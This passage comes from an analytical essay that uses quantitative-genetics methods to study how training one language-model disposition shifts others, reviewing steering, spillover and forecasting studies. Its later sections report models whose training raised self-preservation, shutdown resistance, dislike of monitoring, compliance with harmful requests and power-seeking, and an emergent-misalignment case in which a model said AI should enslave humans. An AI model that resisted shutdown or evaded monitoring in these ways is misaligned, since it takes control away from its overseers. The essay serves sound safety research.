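In the sheep flock, both ratios are 0.6, so r is 0.6. In a model, warmth training might raise sycophancy by 0.4 per unit of warmth, while sycophancy training raises warmth by 0.9 per unit of sycophancy. The product of these ratios, r², is 0.36, so r is again 0.6. The ratios differ only because warmth is easier to move than sycophancy. If the ratios had opposite signs, r² would be negative, and no symmetric response matrix could describe the results.

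A selection experiment can also settle a disagreement between estimates. In three breeds of guide dogs, estimates of the genetic correlation between two measures of hip quality were about three times as large with one statistical method as with another. *Genetic improvement of hip-extended scores in 3 breeds of guide dogs* suggests judging the methods by how well their estimates predict the change in one measure when breeders select on the other.

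### Can cheap correlations replace expensive ones?

James Cheverud argued in 1988 that phenotypic correlations, which are easy to measure, can often replace genetic ones. He compared 41 pairs of published matrices. Across all the pairs, the two kinds of correlation had only broadly similar patterns, and the squared genetic correlations were much higher on average. In the studies with the largest samples, the patterns were very similar and the squared genetic correlations were only slightly higher. Cheverud concluded that much of the apparent disagreement came from error in the genetic estimates.

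*Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations* (2018) describes the relationship between the two kinds of correlation as robust across plant and animal species. Substituting phenotypic correlations for genotypic ones works less well for life-history traits such as lifespan, and even where the overall patterns agree, a single phenotypic correlation can be far from its genotypic counterpart, according to *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*.

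Heritability explains some of the failures. If two traits have the same heritability h², their phenotypic correlation is

r_P = h² × r_G + (1 − h²) × r_E

where r_G is the genetic correlation and r_E the environmental one. In the flock this gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. With a heritability of 0.1 it would be 0.24, and three quarters of that would come from the environment. *Genomic Heritabilities and Correlations of 17 Traits Related to Obesity* found this problem in Japanese data. Each of the three traits with low heritability had at least one phenotypic correlation that differed from the genetic one by more than 0.3.

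Cheverud thought the substitution works because genes and environments act on growth in similar ways. All training likewise acts on a model through shared parameters, which is a reason to expect differences between models to reveal the response matrix, but those differences also depend on the pressures applied, so they don't always reveal it. Suppose many companies start from the same model, with response matrix R, and each applies its own pressures β. Each model then changes by Rβ, and the covariance matrix of the scores across models is RBR, where B is the covariance matrix of the pressures.

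Suppose the response matrix R has variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 between warmth and sycophancy. If companies choose the training pressures on the two traits independently, the scores correlate at 0.88 across models, above the 0.6 in R. But most companies want warmth without sycophancy. If the pressures correlate at −0.88, the scores don't correlate at all, and if the pressures correlate at −0.95, the scores correlate at −0.42. The correlation across models can therefore have the wrong sign even when every model has the same response matrix.

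Reward covariances and gradients avoid this problem because they come from the model that the developer plans to train. They also allow larger samples, since a developer can draw 10,000 answers from one model but can't find 10,000 comparable models. Researchers still have to test whether these measures predict the results of a full training run. To do this with Cheverud's approach, they need estimates that take little compute and estimates that take a lot, for the same dispositions in the same models. The experiment by Hunter and colleagues on 24 dispositions provides the second kind.

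### Steering between the Big Five personality traits

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, measured how steering a model on one of the Big Five human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) affects the others. For each trait, they generated 500 first-person statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. They presented each statement to the model as its own answer to "Tell me about yourself" and averaged the resulting activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, for each set. The steering vector is half the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes shifts the text toward or away from the trait.

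They did this in 13 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In each model, they steered every trait up and down at ten strengths, starting from zero, and scored all five traits in short answers to everyday situations. The targeted trait usually changed in proportion to the strength of the steering. A straight line explained at least 75 percent of the variation in 96 percent of these trends, but in only 56 percent of the trends for the other traits. Doubling the steering therefore often doesn't double the side effects, although some of these effects may have been too small to stand out from noise.

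In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues checked four pairs of traits for this pattern. They counted a pair as a match only if all its defined correlations had the expected sign, whichever trait they steered and in whichever direction.

| Pair | Models that matched the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 10 of 13 |
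| Neuroticism and agreeableness | 9 of 13 |
| Extraversion and openness | 4 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | 1 of 13 |

No model matched the human pattern on all four pairs, and 24 of the 52 cases (46 percent) matched. Four independent coin flips would all come out right only 6 percent of the time, so the models share part of the human pattern. Human data would still be a poor basis for forecasting the side effects of steering.

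Blas and colleagues also report a leakage score, which was 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B. They describe it as how far the other traits move per unit of steering on the target trait, but they calculate it from correlations, which don't measure distance. For example, if openness rises evenly from 2 to 4 while agreeableness rises evenly from 3.00 to 3.02, their correlation is 1, even though agreeableness moves only a hundredth as far.

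The analysis also inflated the leakage score by using only trends in which a straight line explained at least 75 percent of the variation. In absolute value, each such trend has a correlation of at least 0.87 with steering strength, so any two must have a correlation of at least 0.5 with each other. The researchers then averaged the correlations from steering up and steering down. That average can fall below 0.5 in absolute value only when the two correlations have opposite signs, so the leakage score mostly measures how consistent the signs are.

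The scoring method could also create cross-effects. The classifiers were trained on the same statements that produced the steering vectors, and they scored each answer's style without the question as input. If the statements for agreeableness and conscientiousness share a polite tone, steering toward one will raise the score for the other.

Steering predicts the side effects of training only if training shifts the activations in much the same direction. Steering toward warmth with a vector v changes sycophancy by roughly the steering strength times the inner product of v and the gradient of sycophancy with respect to the activations. Training changes parameters instead, and the resulting change in activations can vary from prompt to prompt. The matrix of steering effects also need not be symmetric, since v may not point along the gradient of warmth.

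### Do training effects carry over to other models?

Reusing one measurement of the response matrix would take much less work than measuring it for every new model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested a related shortcut. They described a person in the prompt and changed one attribute at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk. The persona effect is the resulting change in the log odds that the model picks answer A over answer B. They measured the effects of 57 attributes in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was one model before and after a stage of training.

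In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. The researchers fitted a separate multiplier for each combination on 181 questions and tested the predictions on 45 new ones. Compared with a single multiplier for all effects, separate multipliers reduced the error by a further 3.1 percent of the total squared effect in OLMo-3 and 1.3 percent in Qwen2.5. The improvement was not reliable in the other five pairs.

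Borrowing multipliers from another model usually made predictions worse. Even when rescaled to fit the new model, the borrowed multipliers predicted less well than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. Transfers between Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1, which share a base model, gave no reliable benefit in either direction.

One multiplier worked much better for DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, than for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The error was 22 to 31 percent of the error from predicting no change for DPO, and 63 to 97 percent for SFT. The side effects of some training methods may therefore be easier to forecast than those of others.

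Rewording the prompts also changed the multipliers. After Zhou and colleagues subtracted the means, the correlations between the old and new multipliers were between 0.15 and 0.63. The uncentered correlations were much higher, at 0.97 to 0.99, because most multipliers are positive, which alone makes two sets look alike. Spillover matrices can look similar for the same reason if a common shift dominates both.

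These experiments measured responses to personas, not spillover between dispositions. Still, they are a reason to measure side effects in the model one plans to train and to check them with differently worded prompts.

### How sampling error creates dominant and forbidden directions

Suppose 19 dispositions are completely uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Every eigenvalue of their true covariance matrix is 1, so no direction has more variance than any other. A researcher who scores 80 models will still find that the sample covariance matrix has a largest eigenvalue near 2.2 and a smallest near 0.26. This happens because some dispositions correlate by chance in a finite sample, and the largest and smallest eigenvalues correspond to combinations of dispositions where those chance correlations add up or cancel.

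The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Fan and Johnstone (2016), in *Eigenvalue Distributions of Variance Components Estimators in High-Dimensional Random Effects Models*, extended to genetic covariance matrices, describes this spread. For p uncorrelated traits and n independent observations, the sample eigenvalues lie approximately between

(1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))²

| Observations of 19 uncorrelated traits | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
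|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.01 | 3.57 |
| 80 | 0.26 | 2.21 |
| 400 | 0.61 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

With 80 models, the strongest direction would appear to have more than eight times the variance of the weakest. Someone who treated this matrix as a response matrix would conclude that training moves dispositions easily in one direction and hardly at all in another.

A dominant axis is credible only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce. By a formula in *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, the largest eigenvalue in the 80-model example would exceed about 2.3 by chance in only one sample in 20. The dominant axis in Petrova and Burden's data easily passes such a test. With 37 uncorrelated behaviors and 24 models, the largest eigenvalue would be about 5, but the average correlation of 0.54 in their data implies one of at least 20. A common cause such as general capability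 might still explain that axis.

The same data can't show that any direction is forbidden. Scores from 24 models vary in at most 23 directions, so at least 14 of the 37 eigenvalues must be zero even if no direction is forbidden.

Mezey and Houle (2005), in *The Dimensionality of Genetic Variation for Wing Shape in Drosophila melanogaster*, point out that many reports of directions with no genetic variance came from small samples, mostly without confidence intervals. They measured 20 aspects of wing shape in a large breeding experiment with fruit flies and recalculated the genetic covariance matrix for 1,000 random resamplings of the data. Their best estimate was that all 20 directions had genetic variance, with lower 95 percent limits of 17 in females and 18 in males.

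Sampling error is worse for the genetic covariance matrix, G, than for an ordinary covariance matrix, because geneticists obtain G by subtracting the variation within families from the variation between them, and both estimates contain errors. Pavlyshyn, Johnstone and Sztepanacz (2022), in *Comparison of REML methods for the study of phenome-wide genetic variation*, simulated 50 uncorrelated traits in the offspring of 100 fathers. A standard method set many eigenvalues to zero and overestimated a few others, although all the true values were positive. Sampling error is also worse for a spillover matrix if researchers subtract a control model's change from every trained model's change, because errors in the control then enter every row.

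### How geneticists correct for sampling error

One safeguard is to estimate the matrices that chance alone would produce. *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence* did this by randomly reassigning the labels of inbred lines and experimental blocks 1,000 times and estimating G each time. Only features of the original G that stand out from these randomized estimates need a genetic explanation.

Another approach is to pull the estimate toward more stable values. The extreme eigenvalues are biased but their average is not, so Hayes and Hill proposed moving all eigenvalues toward the average, which they called bending. Moving the values 2.21 and 0.26 halfway toward 1 gives 1.61 and 0.63. Meyer (2011), in *Performance of penalized maximum likelihood in estimation of genetic covariances matrices*, simulated several corrections for five and nine traits. Two of the best were a version of bending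 on a logarithmic scale and pulling the genetic correlations toward the phenotypic ones, which relies partly on Cheverud's argument. In small to moderate samples, the corrected matrices were substantially closer to the true ones. However, pulling genetic correlations toward phenotypic ones adds bias when the two truly differ.

*Bayesian Sparse Factor Analysis of Genetic Covariance Matrices* (Runcie and Mukherjee, 2012) handles hundreds or thousands of traits by assuming that a few underlying factors cause most of the covariance and that each affects only some of the traits. This assumption keeps noise from obscuring the signal, but Pavlyshyn and colleagues warn that it may make too many directions appear to lack variance. *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model* (Johnstone, Wu and Xie, 2026) instead assumes that the eigenvalues decline along a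 simple curve and estimates the curve's few parameters.

Such corrections could also improve spillover matrices. But a researcher who pulls a realized matrix toward an easily made forecast can't use the corrected matrix to test that forecast, because the correction has made the two more alike.

### Confounds and a better design

More data reduces sampling error but leaves systematic errors in place.

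| Problem | False pattern it can create | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several dispositions scored on the same answers | One unusually long or odd answer changes several scores at once | Separate prompts for each disposition |
| One judge for all dispositions | A good general impression raises every score | One disposition per call and a second, unrelated judge |
| Scores near the minimum or maximum | A disposition seems unaffected by training, or seems to change in one direction only | Prompts that produce intermediate scores, analyzed as log odds |
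| One training run per disposition | Accidents of that run look like spillover | Several runs with different random seeds |
| Related models counted as independent | Sampling error looks smaller than it is | Analysis by model family |

Even a small bias in the judge can create a dominant axis. Suppose the judge's general impression of an answer accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each of 19 otherwise unrelated scores. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.2, and the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 18 × 0.2 = 4.6, about a quarter of the total variance. Pavlyshyn and colleagues note a similar problem in genetics, where environmental variation can pull the estimated main direction of genetic variance toward itself and exaggerate its size. However, a developer who plans to use the same judge as the reward in RL should keep its bias in the forecast, because training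 will reward whatever the judge scores highly.

Log odds help near the ends of a scale because a rise from 98 to 98.7 percent is about as large in log odds as one from 50 to 60 percent. They can't help with a behavior that never appears, such as the discouragement of friendships in the duck experiment. Researchers would need prompts that produce the behavior at least occasionally.

Training runs with different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples, correspond to replicate lines in a selection experiment. All the scores in one row of a spillover matrix come from the same trained model, so a chance effect in a single run can affect the whole row and look like a real pattern.

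A study of ten dispositions could address these problems as follows:

1. Write two sets of test prompts for each disposition, worded differently, and share no prompts between dispositions.
2. Before any training, calculate the forecasts from reward covariances, gradients and steering in the starting model, and from score correlations across other models. Publish them.
3. Train the starting model up and down on each disposition with four seeds, which takes 80 runs. Add eight control runs on neutral data of similar length and style.
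4. Have two judges from different developers score one disposition per call, without knowing which model wrote the answer.
5. Take half the difference between the changes in the "up" and "down" runs as the response. The average of those changes estimates the common shift, which the control runs should roughly reproduce.
6. Compare each forecast with the 90 realized side effects, after subtracting the mean from both. Shuffle the names of the dispositions in one matrix many times to see how much agreement chance would produce.

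Noise would keep even a perfect forecast from matching the realized matrix exactly. *EvolQG*, a software package for evolutionary genetics, corrects for this by dividing the correlation between two matrices by the geometric mean of their repeatabilities. A matrix's repeatability measures how well repeated estimates of it agree. If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the repeatabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.5 / √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.79.

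A forecast can rank the side effects correctly and still make all of them three times too large, so a high correlation alone doesn't justify replacing the training runs with the forecast. Researchers should also check the slope of the realized changes against the forecast ones, and repeat the comparison in at least one other model before using the forecast there.

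## Does training one disposition predictably move the others?

Hunter and colleagues produced the closest thing to a measured G-matrix for language models. They raised 24 dispositions one at a time and scored all the others after each change. The dispositions include cooperation, honesty, narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking, as well as habits of thought such as certainty. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained-only base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

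They used up to four methods on each model. One used a system prompt to tell the model to show the disposition, and another used a few-shot prompt with eight example answers for it to continue from. The other two trained the model, either with SFT on 50 example answers or with GRPO, using the judge's score for the disposition as the reward. Not every method suited every model, which left 240 runs.

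### How they measured spillover

In symbols, the spillover from disposition A to disposition B is:

S(A → B) = score of B after raising A − score of B in the original model

To get the score, the researchers convert the judge's ratings to log odds, average them over the test prompts, and divide by the standard deviation of the log odds for that disposition. They calculate the standard deviation across the prompts for the original model and all versions of it changed by the same method. They call the score's unit logit-z. If the standard deviation is 2, a spillover of 1 would lift an answer rated 50 to about 88, or an answer rated 5 to about 30.

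If a test question for cooperation also measures agreeableness, the two scores will change together even if the dispositions are unrelated. The researchers therefore checked that the judges gave no rating to irrelevant answers, then scored every reference answer on all the other dispositions. They removed questions whose high and low answers differed too much on more than one unintended disposition, had a model rewrite them, and generated new ones where too few were left. A question could still pass if it overlapped with only one other disposition. Some pairs, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap by definition, and the researchers count their joint change as spillover too.

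The researchers excluded the 24 runs, out of 240, in which the targeted disposition rose by less than 0.2. For example, SFT did not make Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron noticeably more agreeable or more caring toward the user, so the SFT matrices for these models have no rows for those two dispositions.

In the median successful run, the other dispositions changed by an average of 0.27 times as much as the target. This ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model. A run that raises its target by 2 units typically changes each other disposition by about half a unit, up or down. There are 23 other dispositions, so the sizes of these side effects add up to about six times the intended change.

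### How accurate are forecasts of the side effects?

The table shows how well different forecasts matched the SFT spillover. The last column converts each rank correlation into the chance of correctly picking the higher of two side effects from the forecast, assuming the forecasts and results both follow a bell curve.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation | Two side effects ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
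| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 | 76% |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| The common shift alone | 0.58 | 70% |
| GRPO on the same model | 0.42 | 64% |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | 62% |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 | 62% |
| Personality correlations in people | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 | 58% |

Even the best of these forecasts leaves much uncertain. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.71 means that only about half of the side effects forecast to be in the top tenth actually are. The uncertainty about any single side effect is still 69 percent of what it would be without a forecast. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which tests to run first, but not which to skip.

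It also takes a full set of training runs on another model. System prompts take much less compute because they need no training. How well few-shot prompts predicted SFT spillover depended heavily on the model. They predicted it at 0.67 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and at only 0.16 in the finished version.

Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts with access to the definitions, test questions and judging instructions, but not the results. The researchers also had it make forecasts using each of eight theories, such as the idea that training selects a persona the model has already learned, but none clearly improved on its forecasts without a theory. With its best theory, it correctly predicted the direction of 64 percent of the side effects, compared with 60 percent for the models' predictions about themselves.

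The personality forecast assumes that raising one disposition moves another as strongly as the two correlate in people. It predicted side effects on narcissism and power-seeking fairly well, but failed for self-preservation, which has no clear counterpart in human personality research. It also missed one of the largest effects in the study, predicting about zero change in agreeableness from training for certainty when the actual change was a drop of 2.2.

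A theory from psychology worked better in an experiment with a narrower question. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. The team trained ten language models on immediate reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one of six core beliefs. They then tested the models with a questionnaire on the untrained parts of Beck's theory, with six possible replies to each item. The models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time, up from 17 percent.

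The team also predicted an effect on behavior before testing it. Models trained on "incapable" reactions were three to six times as likely as models trained on "capable" ones to say "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly. The forecasts were imperfect, since training on "unlovable" raised "worthless" more than it raised "unlovable" itself. Wu and colleagues built their six beliefs around Beck's categories, so the result can't show that his theory is better than others with the same categories.

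### Forecasts from training data and activations

A forecaster can read the training data instead of starting from the name of a disposition. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but induce one of eight behaviors, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read a sample and guessed which behavior each dataset would induce. In 63 percent of trials, they named a behavior that the dataset did induce. Random guesses would have been right half the time, because many datasets induce several behaviors.

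GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 percent of trials, partly because 67 percent of the datasets in the sample made the trained model resist shutdown, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually predicted shutdown resistance when it missed the intended behavior. It named the intended behavior 57 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the researchers and 12.5 percent by chance. The search favored datasets whose effects are hard to guess, so forecasts for ordinary training data should be more accurate.

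Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested forecasts based on a model's internal activations. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, trained four models on 49 of them, one value at a time, and measured the effect on all 66. Forecasts based on the similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Forecasts based on the model's activations in answers that support or oppose each value reached 0.45. That is higher than Claude's 0.35, although the two studies used different dispositions and tests. The activation-based method also requires no training runs for the values themselves.

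The size of a change is harder to forecast than its direction. The method in *From Data to Behavior*, a 2026 paper on forecasting unintended behavior before training, correctly predicted an increase in one such behavior in Qwen2.5-32B, but it predicted a rate of 23 percent, and the rate after training was 63 percent. The personality forecast tended to predict effects that were too large. Where it predicted a sizable effect, the median observed effect was only 63 percent as large.

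### The common shift

The third row of the forecast table is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that links between dispositions explain spillover. To forecast how cooperation training will change narcissism, Hunter and colleagues averaged the changes in narcissism after training on each of the other dispositions. This forecast doesn't take into account that the model was trained for cooperation, yet it is as accurate as forecasting with system prompts.

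The common shift probably also accounts for much of the success of the best forecast. The forecast from the other two models explains about 50 percent of the variance in ranks (the squared correlation), and the common shift explains 34 percent. If the models largely share the same shift, up to two thirds of the variance that the other two models explain is unrelated to the disposition in question.

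To test whether fine-tuning of any kind causes the shift, the researchers trained each model on three neutral datasets, built like the others but not meant to raise any disposition. The table compares the average effects in Qwen3.5-9B.

| Disposition | Common shift | Change after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
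| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The shifts from neutral data and from the disposition datasets agreed in direction, but those from neutral data were much smaller. Across all 24 dispositions and three models, the two sets of shifts correlated at 0.46. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to cause part of the common shift. The rest may come from something the disposition datasets share and the neutral ones lack.

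One possible explanation is the style of the model that wrote the examples. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's dispositions moved toward Qwen3-8B's when it was trained on Qwen's answers (r = 0.90), and toward GPT-4.1-mini's when it was trained on that model's answers (r = 0.71). The correlation for a Nemotron model was only 0.38, which could be chance.

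Another explanation is that fine-tuning undoes some of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. Across the 24 dispositions, the common shift in Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the finished model and its base version, meaning that fine-tuning moved the finished model back toward the base. Extreme scores tend to move toward the middle of the scale after any disturbance, which could create a similar pattern, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for starting scores.

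The shift also appears inside the network. For an earlier set of 24 models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, the researchers calculated how training had changed each model's average activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 24 changes pointed in broadly similar directions, and the part they shared made up about half the length of each. After the researchers removed that part, dispositions that were opposite in behavior were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs.

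Wu and colleagues also saw a common shift. Training on neutral replies alone raised the rate of choosing "worthy" by 14 to 24 percentage points, and training on "worthy" reactions added only 5 to 17 more. Without the neutral runs, most of this increase would have been mistaken for an effect of the belief.

### Are the side effects symmetric?

Because the response matrix is symmetric, the theory predicts that selecting for one disposition changes a second as much as equally strong selection for the second changes the first. Developers could use this to find out which kinds of harmless training might make a model seek power. They would train a test model to seek power and see which harmless dispositions also change.

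Hunter and colleagues used the effect of training one disposition on another to predict the effect of training the second on the first. This worked moderately well for GRPO, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but poorly for SFT, at 0.18. For example, SFT for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while SFT for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

Selection experiments on animals also produce asymmetric responses, usually after gene frequencies have changed. These training runs were short, so their asymmetry may have other causes.

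If a model already has the highest possible honesty score, no training can raise it, but training for the opposite of honesty can still lower it a lot. The researchers excluded cases in which a floor or ceiling on the scale might have hidden the mirrored effect, so these limits can't be the main reason it was missing.

**Single runs and the common shift.** Each combination of model, method and disposition had only one run, so chance makes mirrored effects differ. The common shift also makes them differ, because it adds one fixed amount to narcissism and another to honesty. A rough calculation suggests that these two factors explain only part of the asymmetry. The three models' SFT results correlate at about 0.69, which they could not do if chance dominated. The common shift accounts for about 0.34 of the variance, so at least 0.35 is both repeatable and specific to the trained disposition.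 If all of that were symmetric, mirrored effects would correlate at 0.35 or more, about twice the observed value.

The symmetry is exact only for small updates. The number of updates doesn't explain why SFT was less symmetric than GRPO, because SFT took about seven on the Qwen models and GRPO took up to 15. However, each SFT update may have changed the model more.

The most plausible explanation is that the SFT examples contained extra content. GRPO rewarded the judge's score for the disposition itself, which is the kind of pressure the theory assumes. SFT trained the model to imitate example answers, which never express one disposition alone. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) analyzes fine-tuning on a few examples and points out that each update is a combination of the examples' gradients. The side effect on narcissism therefore depends on how the narcissism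 gradient overlaps with the gradients of the 50 example answers, and those gradients may differ from the gradient of the honesty score.

In the invented model of warmth and sycophancy, warm examples that also flattered a little raised sycophancy by 0.9 instead of 0.6. Suppose that the sycophantic examples are rather curt, with a pressure of (−0.5, 1). Then:

sycophancy training changes warmth by 1 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1

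The response matrix is symmetric here, but one side effect is nine times as large as the other. If the sycophantic examples were a little curter still, the smaller effect would be negative.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, found a similar asymmetry in skills rather than dispositions. In 751 supervised fine-tuning runs, they trained models on different mixtures of eight kinds of question about scientific papers, such as definitions and questions that require several steps of reasoning. They estimated how much training on each kind helps or hurts the others, compared with training on an average kind. The effect of one kind on another correlated with the effect in the opposite direction at only 0.26 to 0.30. On Qwen3-32B, training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 percentage points, while training on multi-step questions lowered accuracy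 on definitions by 1.2 points. Comparing each kind with the average removes any shift common to all of them, and the researchers confirmed the asymmetry statistically for individual pairs, so neither a common shift nor chance explains it.

The matrices of Liu and colleagues are more symmetric. They report how well each matrix correlates with a symmetrized version of itself, in which every effect is averaged with its mirror image. If mirrored effects correlate at r, this figure is about

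√((1 + r) / 2)

which is 0.71 even when r is zero. The reported values were 0.86 or 0.87 for SFT and 0.90 to 0.92 for DPO. Solving for r gives about 0.5 for SFT and 0.62 to 0.69 for DPO. DPO may do better because any tone or length that a preferred answer shares with the rejected one largely cancels out, leaving less extra content.

Their SFT result is still well above the 0.18 in the other study. They used 5,000 examples per value instead of 50, so quirks of single examples mattered less. Some of their values also overlap in meaning. For 116 pairs, the descriptions were so similar that the researchers wrote no test scenarios pitting the two values against each other. Training on either value in an overlapping pair will also raise the other.

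### A property of the model or of the data?

In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the patterns of side effects from SFT and GRPO in the same model agreed at only 0.42. The patterns from the same SFT examples in different models agreed much better, at 0.71. If the spillover matrix described the model as G describes a herd in genetics, SFT and GRPO would have produced the same pattern in the same model, just as two breeders who select on the same trait with equal strength should see the same correlated response.

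The other studies also suggest that much of the pattern comes from the data. Siboni and Rostami found that the effects they measured in Qwen3-32B and in a Mistral model correlated at 0.88. Ye and colleagues used only one small model to search for their datasets, but 72 percent of the datasets induced the same behavior in all five other models tested, including one eight times as large. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess, 53 percent induced the same behavior in all five.

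One can express this by adding a matrix of actual pressures, D, in which each row lists what one dataset really pushes on. Leaving out the common shift, the spillover matrix is then

S = D × response matrix

If each dataset pushed only on its own disposition, and all pushed equally hard, D would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and S would equal the response matrix. With real examples, D doesn't have this form and isn't symmetric, so S depends on the datasets as well as the model. A developer who rewrites the cooperation examples therefore can't rely on spillover measured with the old ones.

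### Three groups of dispositions

Despite all this, the dispositions do not change in 24 unrelated ways. Hunter and colleagues took 19 of them and applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why scores change together. They treated the 73 to 89 changed versions of each model as a population, much as a psychologist would treat a group of people, and first subtracted the average spillover of each method. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

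| Factor | Dispositions that rise together | Dispositions that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy | |
| 2 | agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals | punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

The factors were nearly the same in all three models. On a scale where 1 means identical factors, each model's factors matched those of the other two at 0.92 or more, while 95 percent of the comparisons with shuffled data fell below 0.58. However, two of the three are versions of the same model, and all three had the same training examples, test questions and judge. A different judge or new examples would be a harder test.

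Sycophancy is in the same factor as power-seeking and narcissism, not with agreeableness as one might expect. Cooperation and agreeableness are also in different factors, which helps explain why forecasts from human personality failed for cooperation. Self-preservation is in none of the three factors, yet harmless training raised it more often than any other worrying disposition, so a developer who tracked only these factors would miss it.

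### Harmful side effects of harmless training

Several harmless-looking kinds of SFT raised harmful dispositions in all three models. The figures are averages in logit-z.

| Training for | Raised | By |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | complying with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Risk-taking | complying with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | punitiveness | 0.62 |
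| Rule-based ethics | self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | spitefulness | 0.56 |

If the standard deviation is again 2, an increase of 0.84 would raise an answer's compliance rating from 5 to about 23, and an increase of 1.10 would raise its self-preservation rating from 5 to about 34.

The total change is what matters to a developer about to release such a model. But these figures include the common shift, so they don't establish that cooperation and compliance are closely linked. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on other dispositions raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average. Much of the effect of cooperation training may therefore be a change that almost any of the datasets would have produced.

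The same doubt applies to self-preservation. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, two thirds of the sampled datasets made models resist shutdown, whatever behavior the search had aimed for. They suspect that fine-tuning makes a model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. A model that stopped giving stock answers would score higher on self-preservation even without any particular link to claims of sentience. To test for such a link, one would compare the 1.10 change in self-preservation with the average change after all the other training runs.

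There is independent evidence of a link, though. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. According to a summary by Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, the models expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. None of these attitudes appeared in the training text. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models, which suggests that this side effect depends on the model as well as the data.

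In a related experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues used GRPO to reward five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They also trained a second copy of each model in the opposite direction, with five random seeds for every version. Comparing the two copies cancels most of the shift they share. The training questions included "Do you want to continue existing?", so the experiment can't show whether self-preservation follows from claims of feeling. More distant dispositions changed only slightly. The models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, but they gave the correct answer 0.2 to 1.6 points more often when users stated an opinion about the answer.

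Lowering one desirable disposition can also worsen performance more broadly. Fitz and Romero (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found that models made less conscientious did worse on tests of truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell, so part of the decline may be a general loss of ability rather than a link between conscientiousness and honesty.

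## Why does narrow training sometimes shift many dispositions together?

In the median run by Hunter and colleagues, a typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. Other experiments have produced side effects far more serious than the trained behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with uncommented code that contained a security flaw. On new coding tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as intended. But when users asked about other things, it sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

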